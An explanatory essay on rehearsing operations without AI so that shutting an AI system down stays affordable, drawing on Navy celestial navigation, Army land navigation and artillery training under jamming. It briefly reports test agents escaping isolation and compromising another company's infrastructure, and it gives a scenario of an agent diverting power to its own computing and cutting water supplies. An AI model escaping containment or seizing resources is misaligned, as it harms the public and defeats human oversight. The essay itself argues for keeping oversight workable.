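# Rehearsing operations without AI to keep shutdown feasible

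## Why stopping an AI system can be possible but unaffordable

A no-AI exercise is a planned period in which an organisation does its work, real or simulated, with specified AI systems switched off. It is meant to address a difficulty with shutdown (stopping an AI system already in use). A hospital, bank or ministry may have a working off switch and an official with clear authority to use it, but still leave the system running through a serious warning because too much work would go undone without it.

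Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the phrase "kill switch" hides most of what stopping an AI system involves. Stopping is an institutional practice that requires more than a technical device. Somebody must hold the authority to stop the system, evidence must justify using that authority, and the law must settle whose judgement of the danger counts. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to the machines, yet still find intervention increasingly difficult because it depends on the system and has no workable alternative.

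### How the cost of stopping rises

The argument is that when work moves to AI, an organisation loses the skills, staff posts and procedures people used to do it. An interruption then costs more, so those in charge accept more risk before ordering one. Regular exercises without AI might keep that cost down. Armed forces already train this way for what they call a denied or degraded environment, in which an enemy or a fault removes or weakens navigation, communications or computing. Enemies usually do this by jamming, which drowns out a signal, or spoofing, which sends a false one that the receiver accepts.

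An organisation that delegates work to an AI system may lose the ability to take it back. This step in the argument needs the most defence. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, describes organisations short of skilled staff and tacit knowledge, and less confident in human decisions than before. The reasoning goes back to Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", which pointed out that people relieved of routine tasks are badly prepared to step in when they must. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken individuals' critical thinking and encourage them to trust outputs without enough scrutiny. This evidence falls well short of showing that a whole department can no longer function.

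Stopping an AI system becomes harder when people lose trained abilities through lack of use, known as skill decay, and also when their jobs disappear. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) warns that cutting entry-level jobs leaves fewer people to become experts later and raises the cost of recovery. It suggests using some of the efficiency gained from AI for "AI-off drills".

A fallback is a prepared way to continue a service after losing a system it relies on. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, which is mainly about British financial firms, Shelby (2026) calls a fallback fictional if the firm has let the manual process behind it wither, whatever is written in its risk register. A real fallback needs staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise it often enough. Shelby imagines a firm that puts an AI assistant in front of its customers but keeps a contact centre able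 to handle the full volume of queries. The firm could then tolerate losing the assistant. But shrinking the contact centre is an obvious way to save money, and past a certain point each cut removes some of the fallback without anyone recording it. The example is invented, but it is fairly easy to believe because it requires no bad faith and no decision to become dependent.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned the same process into a simulation. Write S for the skill people have and D for the share of tasks they delegate, both between 0 and 1. (The paper's own letter for skill is H, which stands for harm below.) Skill then changes over time as

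dS/dt = α(S + ε)(1 − S)(1 − D) − βSD

The α term represents learning, which happens only on the share (1 − D) of tasks that people still do themselves. Learning builds on existing skill, and the small constant ε allows for relearning from nothing. The β term represents forgetting, which grows with delegation. In a second equation, D rises whenever the AI's capability, K, exceeds the person's skill, S, and it rises faster when other people are delegating too. Lost skill therefore widens the gap between person and AI, which leads to more delegation and less practice. In the simulations, average skill settles at 0.59 when K is 0.85, and at 0.16 when K is 0.90. Recovery from near zero is extremely slow even with the AI gone, so if the model is roughly right, an organisation cannot expect to relearn the work during the interruption.

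In a model by Park and colleagues, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks unaided left 92 per cent more skill than the baseline run, and periodic AI failures raised skill 2.7-fold. Neither figure was measured in a real exercise. They set the model's forgetting rate from published findings on students, endoscopists, satellite navigation users and pilots, but used only one point in time for each group, and a curve with a free parameter can always be fitted to one point. In a broader test, the model closely fits school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but the test uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Doing a fifth of all tasks unaided throughout the year is also far more practice than an annual drill would give.

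### When an interruption is worth its cost

The link between cost and willingness to stop fits in one line. Stop when

p × H > C

Stopping an AI system is justified when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the cost of interruption, or pH > C. Here p is the probability that continuing causes harm, H is the size of that harm, and C is the cost of interruption, in the same units as H. Stopping is therefore justified only when p is greater than C/H. If an organisation lets C double while H stays the same, a warning must indicate twice the probability of harm to justify stopping.

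Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to assess claims, and its engineers find signs that somebody has tampered with the system. They estimate a 2 per cent chance that running it for another week will do £50 million of damage through wrongful payments and refusals, so the expected harm is £1 million. If the agency still has clerks with enough practice to keep urgent claims moving, a week's interruption costs perhaps £400,000. That is less than the expected harm, so the agency should stop the system. If it let the clerks go years ago, every claim would wait and the interruption would cost £5 million, so by the same comparison it should keep the system running. Without the clerks, the probability of damage would have to exceed 10 per cent, rather than 0.8 per cent, to justify stopping.

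On average, forty-nine out of fifty warnings like this one are false alarms. Stopping for all fifty would cost the practised agency £20 million and save it £50 million. The other agency would spend £250 million to save the same amount, so its managers are not being reckless when they keep the system running, and telling them to take safety more seriously would not change these costs.

In practice, nobody is given a figure for p. Perez recounts how, in July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test broke out of their isolation and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut the attack down without knowing who was behind it, and four days passed before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. When the evidence is this poor, a low C is very useful because it lets people act on a suspicion.

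Stopping often averts only part of the harm, but the rule assumes it averts all of it. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates electricity diverts power to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants stay down for days after the agent is halted, and the population has no other supply. The rule also assumes that whoever decides bears both the harm of continuing and the cost of stopping. Perez notes that the party profiting from continued operation may have no incentive to interrupt it. If the harm would fall on strangers, the H in the calculation will be too small.

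Even when stopping would cause little disruption, people may not do it. Pilots on an unstable landing approach are supposed to abandon it and try again, which uses some fuel and takes a few minutes. They do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures that Perez cites. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. Two incidents are weak evidence, but they suggest that an exercise might help in a way the formula doesn't include, by making people familiar with stopping a system.

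Exercises do not solve the separate problem of a model that resists being stopped. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that existing evidence does not yet establish the catastrophic form of this problem.

### One model, one supplier or all comparable AI

C depends heavily on how many systems are shut down at once. If the shutdown covers one model, the organisation can usually move the work to another, perhaps an older one from the same supplier. This is substitution, in which another model takes over the work rather than people. The organisation has to do some testing and adjustment, and may get poorer results for a while. When a United States government order led Anthropic to withdraw two Claude models from all users in June 2026, other companies' models stayed available.

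A shutdown of all AI systems from one supplier is harder to absorb. Shelby describes a firm whose customer assistant, internal tools and document analysis for new clients all run on a single outside provider. Perhaps none of these uses is critical alone, but they would all fail together. The firm could still switch to a rival if it has built its software to allow this, and if rivals have enough spare capacity when many customers arrive in the same week.

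If all comparable AI is switched off, staff can't turn to another model. Some tasks can revert to older software, such as the fixed rules that banks once used to screen payments, if someone has kept it working. The remaining tasks either stop or pass to people. Human takeover means people doing the work an AI system was doing, to a stated minimum standard, and only switching off all comparable AI tests it fully. An exercise that switches off one model but lets staff use another tests substitution, and it could succeed even if nobody in the office can do the job without AI.

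When humans take over from an AI system, they need to maintain only the minimum service, which is the level of output that must continue during an interruption. This level depends on what people need, not on what the AI normally delivers. The capacity gap is the difference between this level and what the available staff could produce without AI. Exercises can preserve skills and procedures and reveal a capacity gap, but they do not supply the missing staff.

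If one model has a fault or one company is in a dispute, a second AI supplier seems a cheaper safeguard than a workforce practised in working without AI, because all comparable systems are unlikely to be switched off at once. But a second supplier doesn't help if the danger lies in something the models share, or if a government decides that the whole class is unsafe. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe what governments would need for a coordinated halt, including ways to restrict the running of models already trained. They saw no technological hurdle to data-centre controls, such as kill switches for chips, but judged that controls built into the chips themselves did not yet have even functional prototypes.

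### Dependence in research on catastrophic risk

Several recent works on catastrophic risk treat dependence itself as an obstacle to intervention. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety engineering method that traces accidents to failures of control as well as to broken parts. The causes it lists include controllers who see that a system should go offline but are unwilling to act because they depend on it economically, operationally or psychologically. This resembles passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight without any system working against them.

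Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, counts it as an accidental loss of control when a society depends on AI for so long that it loses survival skills or can no longer decide collectively to switch the systems off. Gruetzemacher also states that decision-makers are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know it will cause manageable harm, which is the rule above with a smaller C. The case for exercises rests on this assumption about how officials behave, which is plausible but which Gruetzemacher does not test. Gruetzemacher's accompanying measures concern food, medicines and spare power supply, so extending the point to a trained workforce is a further step, though a natural one.

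Dependence on an AI system can matter even when nobody chooses to stop it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes building an AI whose main goal is to shut itself down, and which does useful work as a second-best goal for as long as containment prevents the shutdown. Conitzer warns that the containment might hold for years while people become extremely dependent on the system, possibly for their existence. If the system then managed to shut itself down, they would incur all of C at a time they had not chosen.

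Sienicki and Sienicki give the fullest account of where dependence fits. Their paper, from October 2026, is a failure-mode analysis: it traces the ways in which AI could contribute to catastrophe and the barriers that might prevent it. They make the capacity to intervene a function of six things:

- how well people can locate the dangerous process
- how well they can observe it
- whether anyone has effective authority to act
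- whether the relevant parts can be isolated
- how far important functions depend on the system
- how much independent fallback capacity exists

The function has no weights or estimated values, so it is a checklist. It does show that an organisation could do well on the first four items and still be unable to act.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not regard this outcome as inevitable. They say that independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures can all make an interruption less damaging. A no-AI exercise bears directly on expertise and procedures. Independence depends on how an organisation builds its fallback, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that seemingly separate protective arrangements may fail together if they rely on the same communications, infrastructure or sources of information. If staff could open the manual procedures only through the service they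 had just switched off, they would discover this in the first hour of an exercise, provided the service really was off.

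## Teaching sailors and soldiers to navigate without GPS

The US Navy stopped teaching sailors celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun, moon, planets and stars), and the US Army stopped teaching soldiers to find their way with a map and compass. Both stopped because GPS did the job better, and both later decided they needed the skills back.

### How the Navy dropped celestial navigation and brought it back

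By 1995 GPS could place a ship within feet. In 1996 the Naval Academy in Annapolis, which trains future officers, began a curriculum review, and the reviewers judged its required course on navigating by the stars outdated. According to Military Times, the superintendent consulted the commanders of Navy ships, then cut the course in 1998 and added lessons in computer navigation. Students were relieved because the calculations were long and painful. The decision was defensible, since nobody shut GPS off in the next twenty years.

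*Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, reports that the Academy removed celestial navigation in 2006, that officer training units at civilian universities stopped teaching it in 2000, and that Officer Candidate School did not teach it. The Academy dropped its full course in 1998 but kept some lessons, which probably explains the two dates given for its removal. The Navy also ended celestial training across the fleet in 2006.

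The Navy restored the training for navigators and assistant navigators of surface warships in 2011. It did the same for midshipmen in 2015, after the Chief of Naval Operations directed that the training be required for new officers. Navy sources give different years (2015, 2016 and 2017) for its return for quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who plot the ship's position.

Instructors and students mostly attributed the revival to the threat of cyberattack. A Navy spokeswoman denied that this had played any part in the Academy's decision, according to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*. Arneson thinks ordinary breakdowns, such as electrical failures and satellite malfunctions, are more likely than an attack. Alex Reardon, a lieutenant who taught the new class, had served on a ship that lost all power when its generators flooded. Reardon was not comfortable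 with celestial navigation at the time and found the experience "a little bit scary".

By 2015 few people in the Navy could teach celestial navigation. Terry Carraway, a retired captain, had foreseen this in the early 1980s and set up a foundation to keep in touch with everyone who had taught it. The foundation once had more than 500 navigators, but it disbanded in 2002 as the older navigators died. The Naval Academy turned to the US Merchant Marine Academy at Kings Point, New York, where an instructor shared materials. Merchant marine academies had never stopped teaching the subject because, as Ocean Navigator explains, their students needed it for Coast Guard licences. An officer of the destroyer USS Benfold, writing in gCaptain, admitted to being too rusty to teach it and asked four visiting Kings Point students to work with the ship's quartermasters instead. On their first night they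 fixed the ship's position to within five nautical miles of the GPS reading.

### From a sextant sight to a position

A sextant is a hand-held instrument that uses mirrors and a sliding arm to measure the angle between a star and the horizon. This angle is the star's altitude. Kruse, in *Celestial Navigation*, explains why it helps. At any moment a star stands directly above one point on the Earth, its ground position, and anyone at that point sees it at 90 degrees. The star appears lower as the observer moves away, by one degree for every 60 nautical miles, so

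distance to ground position (nautical miles) = 60 × (90° − altitude)

If the star Vega stands 42° 30.1′ above the horizon, the ship is about 2,850 nautical miles from the point beneath Vega. The navigator turns this into a position as follows:

1. Measure the star's altitude and note the exact time.
2. Correct the reading for known errors, such as the bending of light in the atmosphere.
3. Look up the star's ground position at that time in a nautical almanac.
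4. Work out the circle of places that lie at the right distance from that point, and draw the relevant part of it on the chart as a line.
5. Repeat with other stars. The ship is where the lines cross, or inside the small triangle that three of them usually form.

Because the Earth is turning, a clock error of four seconds can put the calculated position off by a nautical mile. Navigators call the arithmetic in the middle steps sight reduction. They must also see the stars and the horizon at the same time, so star sights are limited to short periods around dawn and dusk, and cloud can prevent even those.

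Without GPS, a skilled navigator can fix a position to within about 1.5 miles, according to an Academy instructor quoted in Military Times, while GPS is accurate to within feet. Beginners do much worse. *Written in the Stars* (Lowe, 2020) describes a quartermaster on the aircraft carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower whose first attempt was off by 40 nautical miles and who reduced the error to 10 with practice. An error of a few miles does no harm in mid-ocean, so the minimum accuracy needed there is far below what GPS normally provides.

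### Three hours of theory or 26 hours with a sextant

In 2015 the Academy added three hours of celestial navigation to an existing navigation course, with slides, homework and tests. A spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that midshipmen learned the theory but not how to use the sextant. The Navy's surface warfare school at Newport, Rhode Island, meanwhile gave serving officers 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice. They learned to reduce sights, plot lines of position, take the noon sight of the sun and use the sun's bearing.

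Three hours of instruction teaches an officer that celestial navigation exists and roughly what it involves, but not well enough to navigate a ship home. One Academy instructor told Brumfiel (2016) that nobody expected the students to become Magellans overnight, and another told Military Times that the Academy was "baby-stepping it" and could expand the teaching later. Some midshipmen also saw celestial navigation at sea on summer cruises.

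The Newport course took officers through the whole procedure, which is the minimum for a usable skill. Civilian training suggests that 26 hours is still fairly short. The Maritime Institute's *Celestial Navigation (Operational Level)*, which meets the international standard for officers in charge of a navigational watch, was scheduled for 5 to 23 October 2026 in Norfolk, Virginia, and priced at $3,500.

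### What it takes to do without GPS at sea

In February 2022 the amphibious assault ship USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego by the stars. Its bridge team did not use GPS, electronic charts or STELLA, the Navy software that does the sight calculations. O'Donnell, a navigation instructor from Newport, and Chlaupek, the ship's navigator, led the voyage and describe it in *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (2025). The ship strayed five miles off its track on the first day and stayed within two miles of it after that. At night the team routinely went 12 hours without a fix, and twice clouds extended the gap beyond 15 hours. A ship that steers one degree wrong for 12 hours at 16 knots goes more than three miles off course, so each correction had to be small and well considered.

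During the voyage, O'Donnell and Chlaupek each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, and the hand calculations alone took three to four hours. Officers and quartermasters had prepared for months, keeping practice plots on paper during two earlier ocean crossings and checking them against GPS. According to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*, sailors in another compartment followed the ship on GPS and had orders to step in if it went ten miles off track, which it never did. The voyage is good evidence that a well-prepared crew with two experts aboard can cross an ocean this way, but much weaker evidence that an average crew could do so after losing GPS without warning.

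O'Donnell and Chlaupek think most navigators could manage a similar voyage if they could use STELLA, which removes the hardest arithmetic. The skill an exercise demands therefore depends on which machines the organisers switch off. This also applies to newer equipment, such as the automatic star tracker described in Daily Euronaval's *Astradia* (2026). According to its French manufacturer, the tracker can locate a ship to within a few hundred metres without GPS, even in daylight. Trials at sea are due from 2027. Using the tracker would be substitution, and it would outperform any sextant, but it would not work on a ship that had lost electrical power.

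Since 2015 the Navy's navigation manual has required every ship to complete a day's work in celestial navigation daily. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the course for ship's navigators whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half said yes. Most admitted that celestial navigation was the first duty they dropped when paperwork piled up. O'Donnell is an instructor campaigning for more practice, and the count was informal, but people rarely claim to have neglected their work when they haven't. The Coast Guard had a similar problem. Its policy told the largest ships to stay proficient, but according to a 2017 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, most of their sextants were handled more for annual inventories than for use by watch officers.

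The Navy's most useful finding for a required no-AI exercise is probably that many ships let the practice lapse because it competed with tasks that somebody was checking, even though a rule required it and the ships had the instruments. As a simple remedy, O'Donnell and Chlaupek propose that navigators hand in the previous day's completed checklist with their noon report.

The Navy has since lengthened its Newport course for navigators from five weeks in 2025 to seven, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. The commander of Naval Surface Forces also now requires all ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean voyages. Graduation and pass rates among enlisted students rose by 17 per cent, which an instructor attributes to the longer course, but these rates measure only classroom performance. Whether crews follow the new order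 any better than the old one will depend on whether captains ask to see their work.

Students at Newport now learn paper methods before electronic charts, which O'Donnell says helps them notice when a display looks wrong. In 2013 the minesweeper USS Guardian ran onto a reef near the Philippines, in part because a digital chart misplaced the reef and the navigation team relied on GPS fixes alone, according to HeraldNet's account of a Navy report. People who can do the work themselves are better placed to catch such an error while the system is still running.

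### Map and compass in the Army

Soldiers must pass the U.S. Army's 22-day Basic Leader Course before they can become sergeants. In 2016 the course included a land navigation test, in which soldiers had to plot points on a map and then find them on the ground. The pass mark was 75 per cent, against 70 per cent for the other parts of the course (U.S. Army, *Basic Leader Course Graduation Requirements*). The Army removed the test in 2018 to make room for classroom teaching, reasoning that each soldier's own unit should be checking basic combat skills (Beynon, 2022, *Land Navigation Is Coming Back to the Army's Basic Leader Course*).

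When the Army tried the test again in 2022, half of roughly 900 soldiers failed. Michael Weimer, the Army's most senior enlisted soldier, concluded that units were either not training the skill or not training it to standard. He also pointed to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where soldiers repeatedly drove the same routes with GPS (Beynon, 2023, *Army Basic Leader Course Will Soon Be Longer and Have Graded Land Navigation*). The failure rate alone can't separate the two explanations, and without a comparable figure from before 2018, it can't show how much harm four years without a graded test did. It does show that the Army had been wrong to assume that units were keeping the skill up.

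Army leaders hoped that grading land navigation at a school soldiers must pass would push units to train for it. They planned to restore it at all 33 schools in 2023, but active-duty schools were still preparing in February 2024. That August, a class at Fort Bliss in Texas became the first there to complete the course without GPS devices, starting its night navigation at three in the morning. *Traditional Land Navigation Returns to the Basic Leader Course* (Trujillo, 2024) quotes an instructor on the usual mistakes, which are that some students do not know how to plot points and others have forgotten. Active-duty soldiers are supposed to train in these skills every year, so this is another requirement that many people had met in the records but not in practice. Rain also washed the plotted points off the maps.

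In that class 98 per cent succeeded, compared with 50 per cent in 2022, but the Fort Bliss students had just had classroom lessons and walked the course in teams for safety. One competent map reader can guide a whole team, so the result shows that the school could get groups round the course but gives little evidence of how many soldiers could do it alone. An office that tests whether each department can take over from AI would have the same difficulty if one long-serving employee did most of the work.

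### What a service has to recover

The Navy had little trouble supplying instruments and texts. The Academy had kept its sextants, which cost about $1,500 each in the 1990s, even though people had asked to buy them when the course ended. A standard textbook was available, and Kings Point supplied teaching materials.

Finding instructors was harder, because when a skill goes unused for long enough, the people who ought to teach it may never have learned it. Smith (2024), in *Return to Land Navigation Training*, reports that the Army had to train and certify all its course instructors in land navigation before they could teach it. The official in charge of the curriculum said the instructors should already be competent, since these were basic skills required of every soldier. Weimer was less optimistic, saying that some first sergeants and battalion command sergeants major had never navigated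 by map and compass.

Time was also scarce, because both services had given the hours to other subjects, which then had their own defenders. The Academy found only three hours for navigation without GPS. In 2023 the Army planned to lengthen the Basic Leader Course by about three days from October 2025, partly to fit land navigation back in. Even a few extra days at a school add significant cost and make attendance harder for part-time soldiers with civilian jobs. After 2006, the Navy took five years to resume teaching its navigators and nine to resume teaching midshipmen, and it was still lengthening its main navigation course in 2026.

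The Navy also had two advantages that an organisation trying to take work back from AI may lack. Another institution had maintained the skill because a licensing rule required it to, and the method had not changed during the gap. A benefits agency that stopped assessing claims by hand ten years ago would have to relearn the work with new rules and forms. If every similar agency had adopted AI at about the same time, it would also have nobody to borrow teachers from.

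## Military exercises under jamming and lost communications

Artillery soldiers depend on each other more than a navigator does, who can work more or less alone with a sextant after losing GPS. One soldier sees the target, another calculates how to hit it and a third aims the gun, and the computers and radios that connect them may all fail together. To practise for this, organisers have to take systems away from a whole unit while it tries to do its job, much as a no-AI exercise would take AI away from a whole office.

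### How organisers take systems away

The most realistic method is to jam the unit's own equipment. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, visiting brigades of several thousand soldiers fight a resident opposing force called Blackhorse. *Armor in a Space-Contested Environment* (Beemer, 2025) describes a rotation there in spring 2025 in which Blackhorse carried out 108 hours of jamming over ten days. The jamming affected voice radio, GPS and the in-vehicle screens that crews use for maps and messages, and it reached every main command post.

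Organisers can also weaken systems inside a simulation. In Virtual Flag: Coalition 26-1, a multinational exercise that the US Air Force runs on linked simulators, players had to make quick decisions with poor communications and incomplete intelligence, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force runs multinational virtual flag exercise at Kirtland*. The simplest method is a white card, a message from an umpire telling a staff officer that, for example, the satellite link is down.

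Soldiers usually get some warning that an exercise will include jamming. *Training for Operations in a Contested Space Domain* (Dupre, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Army's space trainers prepare a unit in stages, starting with eight hours of classes, followed by a demonstration of live jamming on a range and then a field exercise with jamming written into the scenario. By the last stage soldiers know that jamming is likely, but they still have to recognise it when it starts.

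Umpires follow the unit, coach it when it gets stuck and review its performance afterwards. They check whether soldiers noticed the interference, reported it and kept working by other means. *DOD Must Train for 'Degraded' Environments, Official Says* (Garamone, 2011) reports that Paul Kaminski, then chairman of the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board, wanted organisers not only to grade people on how they react to degraded conditions but also to keep making conditions worse until the system breaks. A unit can pass a graded test without anyone learning how much more it could lose before it stopped functioning.

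### Firing artillery without the computer

A computer in an artillery battery's fire direction centre normally calculates how each howitzer should point and sends the figures to a digital system on the gun. In *Do the U.S. Field Artillery's Current Doctrine, Training, and Leadership/Education Domains Allow*, Blackman (2020) sets out what the Army falls back on, and in what order, when parts of this arrangement fail.

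| Mode | Calculating the figures | Aiming the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Computer on the network | Digital system linked to the computer |
| Alternate | Stand-alone computer, off the network | Digital system working, but without the link |
| Contingency | By hand | Back-up sights |
| Emergency | Shortened emergency procedure | Surveying instrument, or another gun already lined up |

The computer can still produce accurate figures without GPS or a network, provided the operator types in the right data. People take over the calculation itself only when the computer is gone too. A battery that has lost GPS, its network and its computer has to work roughly as follows:

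1. Soldiers establish where the guns are and which way they point. For direction they can use an aiming circle, a surveying instrument that relies on the Earth's magnetism, so no enemy can jam it.
2. An observer finds the target's position from a map, a direction and a measured distance, and reports it by voice.
3. The fire direction centre plots guns and target on a chart, measures the range and direction between them, and looks up the gun's elevation in printed firing tables.
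4. The soldiers correct for wind, air temperature and air density. If they can't get weather data, they fire trial rounds and adjust according to where these land.
5. Somebody else checks the figures independently, and the centre passes them to the guns by radio or telephone wire.
6. The crew sets the gun using its back-up sights, lined up on poles or on a landmark at least 1,500 metres away.

Trainees at the Army's artillery school now practise switching during field exercises between the automated method and the manual one, which uses charts, pencils, plotting pins and protractors, according to the U.S. Army's *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'*.

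Blackman, an artillery officer, accepts that digital fire is faster and more accurate. In the one delay he timed, a battery took about 30 minutes longer than it should have to set up because its crews kept trying to fix the GPS on their howitzers. The delay had little to do with calculating by hand. The crews could have set up manually first and looked for the fault later. Office staff who lose an AI system may well similarly spend the first hour waiting for it to come back.

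*How Does a Modern Field Artillery Cannon Battalion Operate in a Degraded* (Leinberger, 2017) collects reports of firing errors. The reports don't give an error rate, but some show how mistakes happen. In November 2015, at a base in Washington state, a howitzer's GPS receiver failed to pick up its satellites properly. Staff skipped the checks that would have revealed the wrong gun position, and a high-explosive shell landed 2,000 metres from its target.

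The other error occurred when a system came back on. During a 2015 exercise, a unit of the 82nd Airborne Division lost its digital link, received a fire mission by voice and carried it out. The same mission was still in the computer's queue. When the link came back, nobody noticed the duplicate target number, and the unit fired again. An exercise that ends when the system comes back on would miss this kind of mistake. A benefits agency that paid urgent claims by hand during an interruption could easily pay them again afterwards.

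Leinberger also studied reports from the fighting between Russia and Ukraine that began in 2014. He judged that artillery there often did not meet all the requirements for accurate fire, mainly because of problems with communications and positioning devices. Both sides have since used jamming as a weapon. *Incorporating Navigation Effects into Synthetic Environments for Improved Cyberspace Training* (Hasan, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023) notes that Ukraine used long-range drones to disrupt GPS for Russian forces.

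Manual methods also need equipment, and units didn't always have it. Army guidance was for batteries to fall back on telephone wire and manual plotting, but Leinberger found neither the wire nor the plotting boards on the official equipment lists of several artillery battalions. The Army also no longer had specialist artillery surveyors, so it taught surveying to senior radar sergeants, who spent 120 hours on it, about a third of their course. An organisation that abolishes a post when it adopts AI may likewise have to train other staff to do the work later.

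### What an umpire saw in 2019

Blackman spent two years as an umpire at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where a brigade arrives for a mock campaign roughly every month. About 20 per cent of the artillery units he saw in the 2019 financial year could switch to manual methods and keep firing. Another 30 per cent had the equipment but needed an umpire's help to use it, and the remaining half had neither the skill nor a full set of equipment. Some had left their manual equipment at home because they didn't expect to need it or weren't comfortable using it. These figures are his own judgements, based on watching a fairly small number of units.

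Units also detected GPS jamming only about 31 per cent of the time, and manual skill is of little use to a crew that doesn't know its GPS is being jammed. Units filed the required report for 24 per cent of the cases they detected, so higher headquarters heard about roughly 7 per cent of the jamming.

Some battery commanders wouldn't fire a gun unless its digital system worked. One howitzer was sound except for a missing cable, but the battery's leaders were unwilling to use it until umpires had given the crew several lessons. It then took part in live firing. Batteries often operated with only four or five of their six guns. If all three batteries in a brigade leave out two guns each, the commander has 12 guns instead of 18, even though the other six are physically able to fire. People fell short of what was needed partly because they lacked confidence, which practice can build fairly cheaply.

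In its 2017 guidance on targeting, quoted by Leinberger, the artillery school asked units to spend only 10 per cent of their training time on back-up methods alone, with 80 per cent on fully working digital devices and 10 per cent on degraded digital systems. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, people did a fifth of all their tasks unaided to preserve skill. The artillery figure is half that, and it applies only to training time, which is just part of a soldier's year.

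The requirements for gun crews were similar. A 155 mm howitzer crew rehearsed 18 kinds of fire mission without ammunition, 14 with everything working, two with degraded systems and two by hand. Its live-fire qualification had eight missions, including one with degraded systems and one by hand.

### Less practice at higher levels of command

The Defense Science Board studied how the armed forces prepared for degraded operations at four levels, from the individual up to strategic command, in *Enhancing Adaptability of U.S. Military Forces*. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Degraded Operations Prep Gets Poor Grade*, Kaminski told reporters that training was best at the lowest level. Marines still turned off GPS and navigated by map and compass, and special operations troops also did some good training. He said that training got worse farther up the chain, and that overall, "We are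 not doing nearly enough."

The artillery's rules followed the same pattern eight years later. They specified which missions a single gun crew had to fire by hand. For platoons, batteries and battalions, they left the choice to the commander, who Blackman points out could meet the requirement with every system working. Every crew in a battalion might therefore have qualified on manual missions even though the battalion had never tried to coordinate them without its network.

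The loss is also harder to stage for a large headquarters. An instructor can switch off a soldier's GPS receiver, but a division's staff usually trains on a computer simulation, where the troops have no real receivers to jam. Organisers have therefore relied on white cards, which Dupre and colleagues find useful but limited. Several people have to plan and deliver each card, which takes so long that staff get few chances to practise. The card also tells staff that something has happened, so they practise responding to the problem but not spotting it. The artillery units Blackman watched in the field often failed to spot such problems.

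Dupre and colleagues proposed building the jamming into the simulation. The Air Force already had a program that did this for GPS-guided weapons by changing their circular error probable, or CEP. This is the radius of a circle, centred on the target, inside which half of the weapons should land:

P(miss distance ≤ CEP) = 0.5

A bomb with a circular error probable (CEP) of 10 metres lands within 10 metres of its target half the time. If a simulated jammer is working near the target, the program increases the CEP, the bomb does less damage, and the damage report reflects this. The staff then have to work out why their strikes are failing, using the same sort of evidence they would get in a war, instead of being handed a card that tells them the cause.

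Five years later, Hasan and colleagues wrote that many Army simulations still modelled GPS too crudely to train people properly, in some cases by keeping the satellites in fixed positions. They built a prototype that passed realistic GPS errors to simulated units, which then navigated and fired using the wrong positions.

The Air Force now runs more exercises aimed at commanders. Bamboo Eagle, which it held in February 2026, tests command and control at tactical and higher levels in a contested environment (SIGNAL Media, *Tightening the Kill Chain*). Such exercises are partly meant to get senior officers used to giving up control. *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) quotes Matt Farmer, an Army analyst, as saying that jamming had made a more decentralised approach necessary. Subordinates who can't reach headquarters have to decide for themselves, and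 they'll decide badly if their commanders have never let them practise.

The same difference is likely in a civilian organisation. A bank can easily take an AI assistant away from one clerk for a day, but taking it away from every department at once, so that managers have to coordinate the response, needs far more preparation and is much easier to postpone.

### Red Flag, before and after

Red Flag is a large air combat exercise that the US Air Force runs from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In February 2011 Kaminski told reporters that when the Air Force first added electronic warfare to the exercise, "they decided not to do it again, because it ruined the whole exercise." This is a single anecdote, and Kaminski didn't say when it happened. But it is easy to believe, because Red Flag gives aircrews a rare chance to fly against many opponents in large formations, and if jamming stops them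 from talking to each other, they may not get to practise much else.

The Air Force was already changing its approach when Kaminski spoke. Red Flag 11-3 opened about two weeks later, on 21 February 2011. *Red Flag cyber operations* (McNabb, 2011) quotes a squadron commander who said the exercise would be more heavily contested and degraded than earlier ones. At Red Flag 13-3 in 2013, an American electronic combat group played the enemy and jammed the other side's communications. Davis-Monthan Air Force Base's *55th ECG excels in Red Flag 13-3* reports that the group's deputy commander acknowledged that large exercises had often left out jamming of radar and communications. That acknowledgment supports the gist of Kaminski's story, if not its details.

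Organisers then began disrupting satellite navigation as well. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fighting Blind* reports that Army and Air Force units interfered with pilots' GPS signals during strike missions at Red Flag-Alaska 16-3. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) describes a mission in which jammers struck while fighter pilots were trying to reach a command aircraft, and cyber attacks disrupted the satellite links of command cells in the rear. This was the last mission of a three-week exercise, after the crews had done most of their other training.

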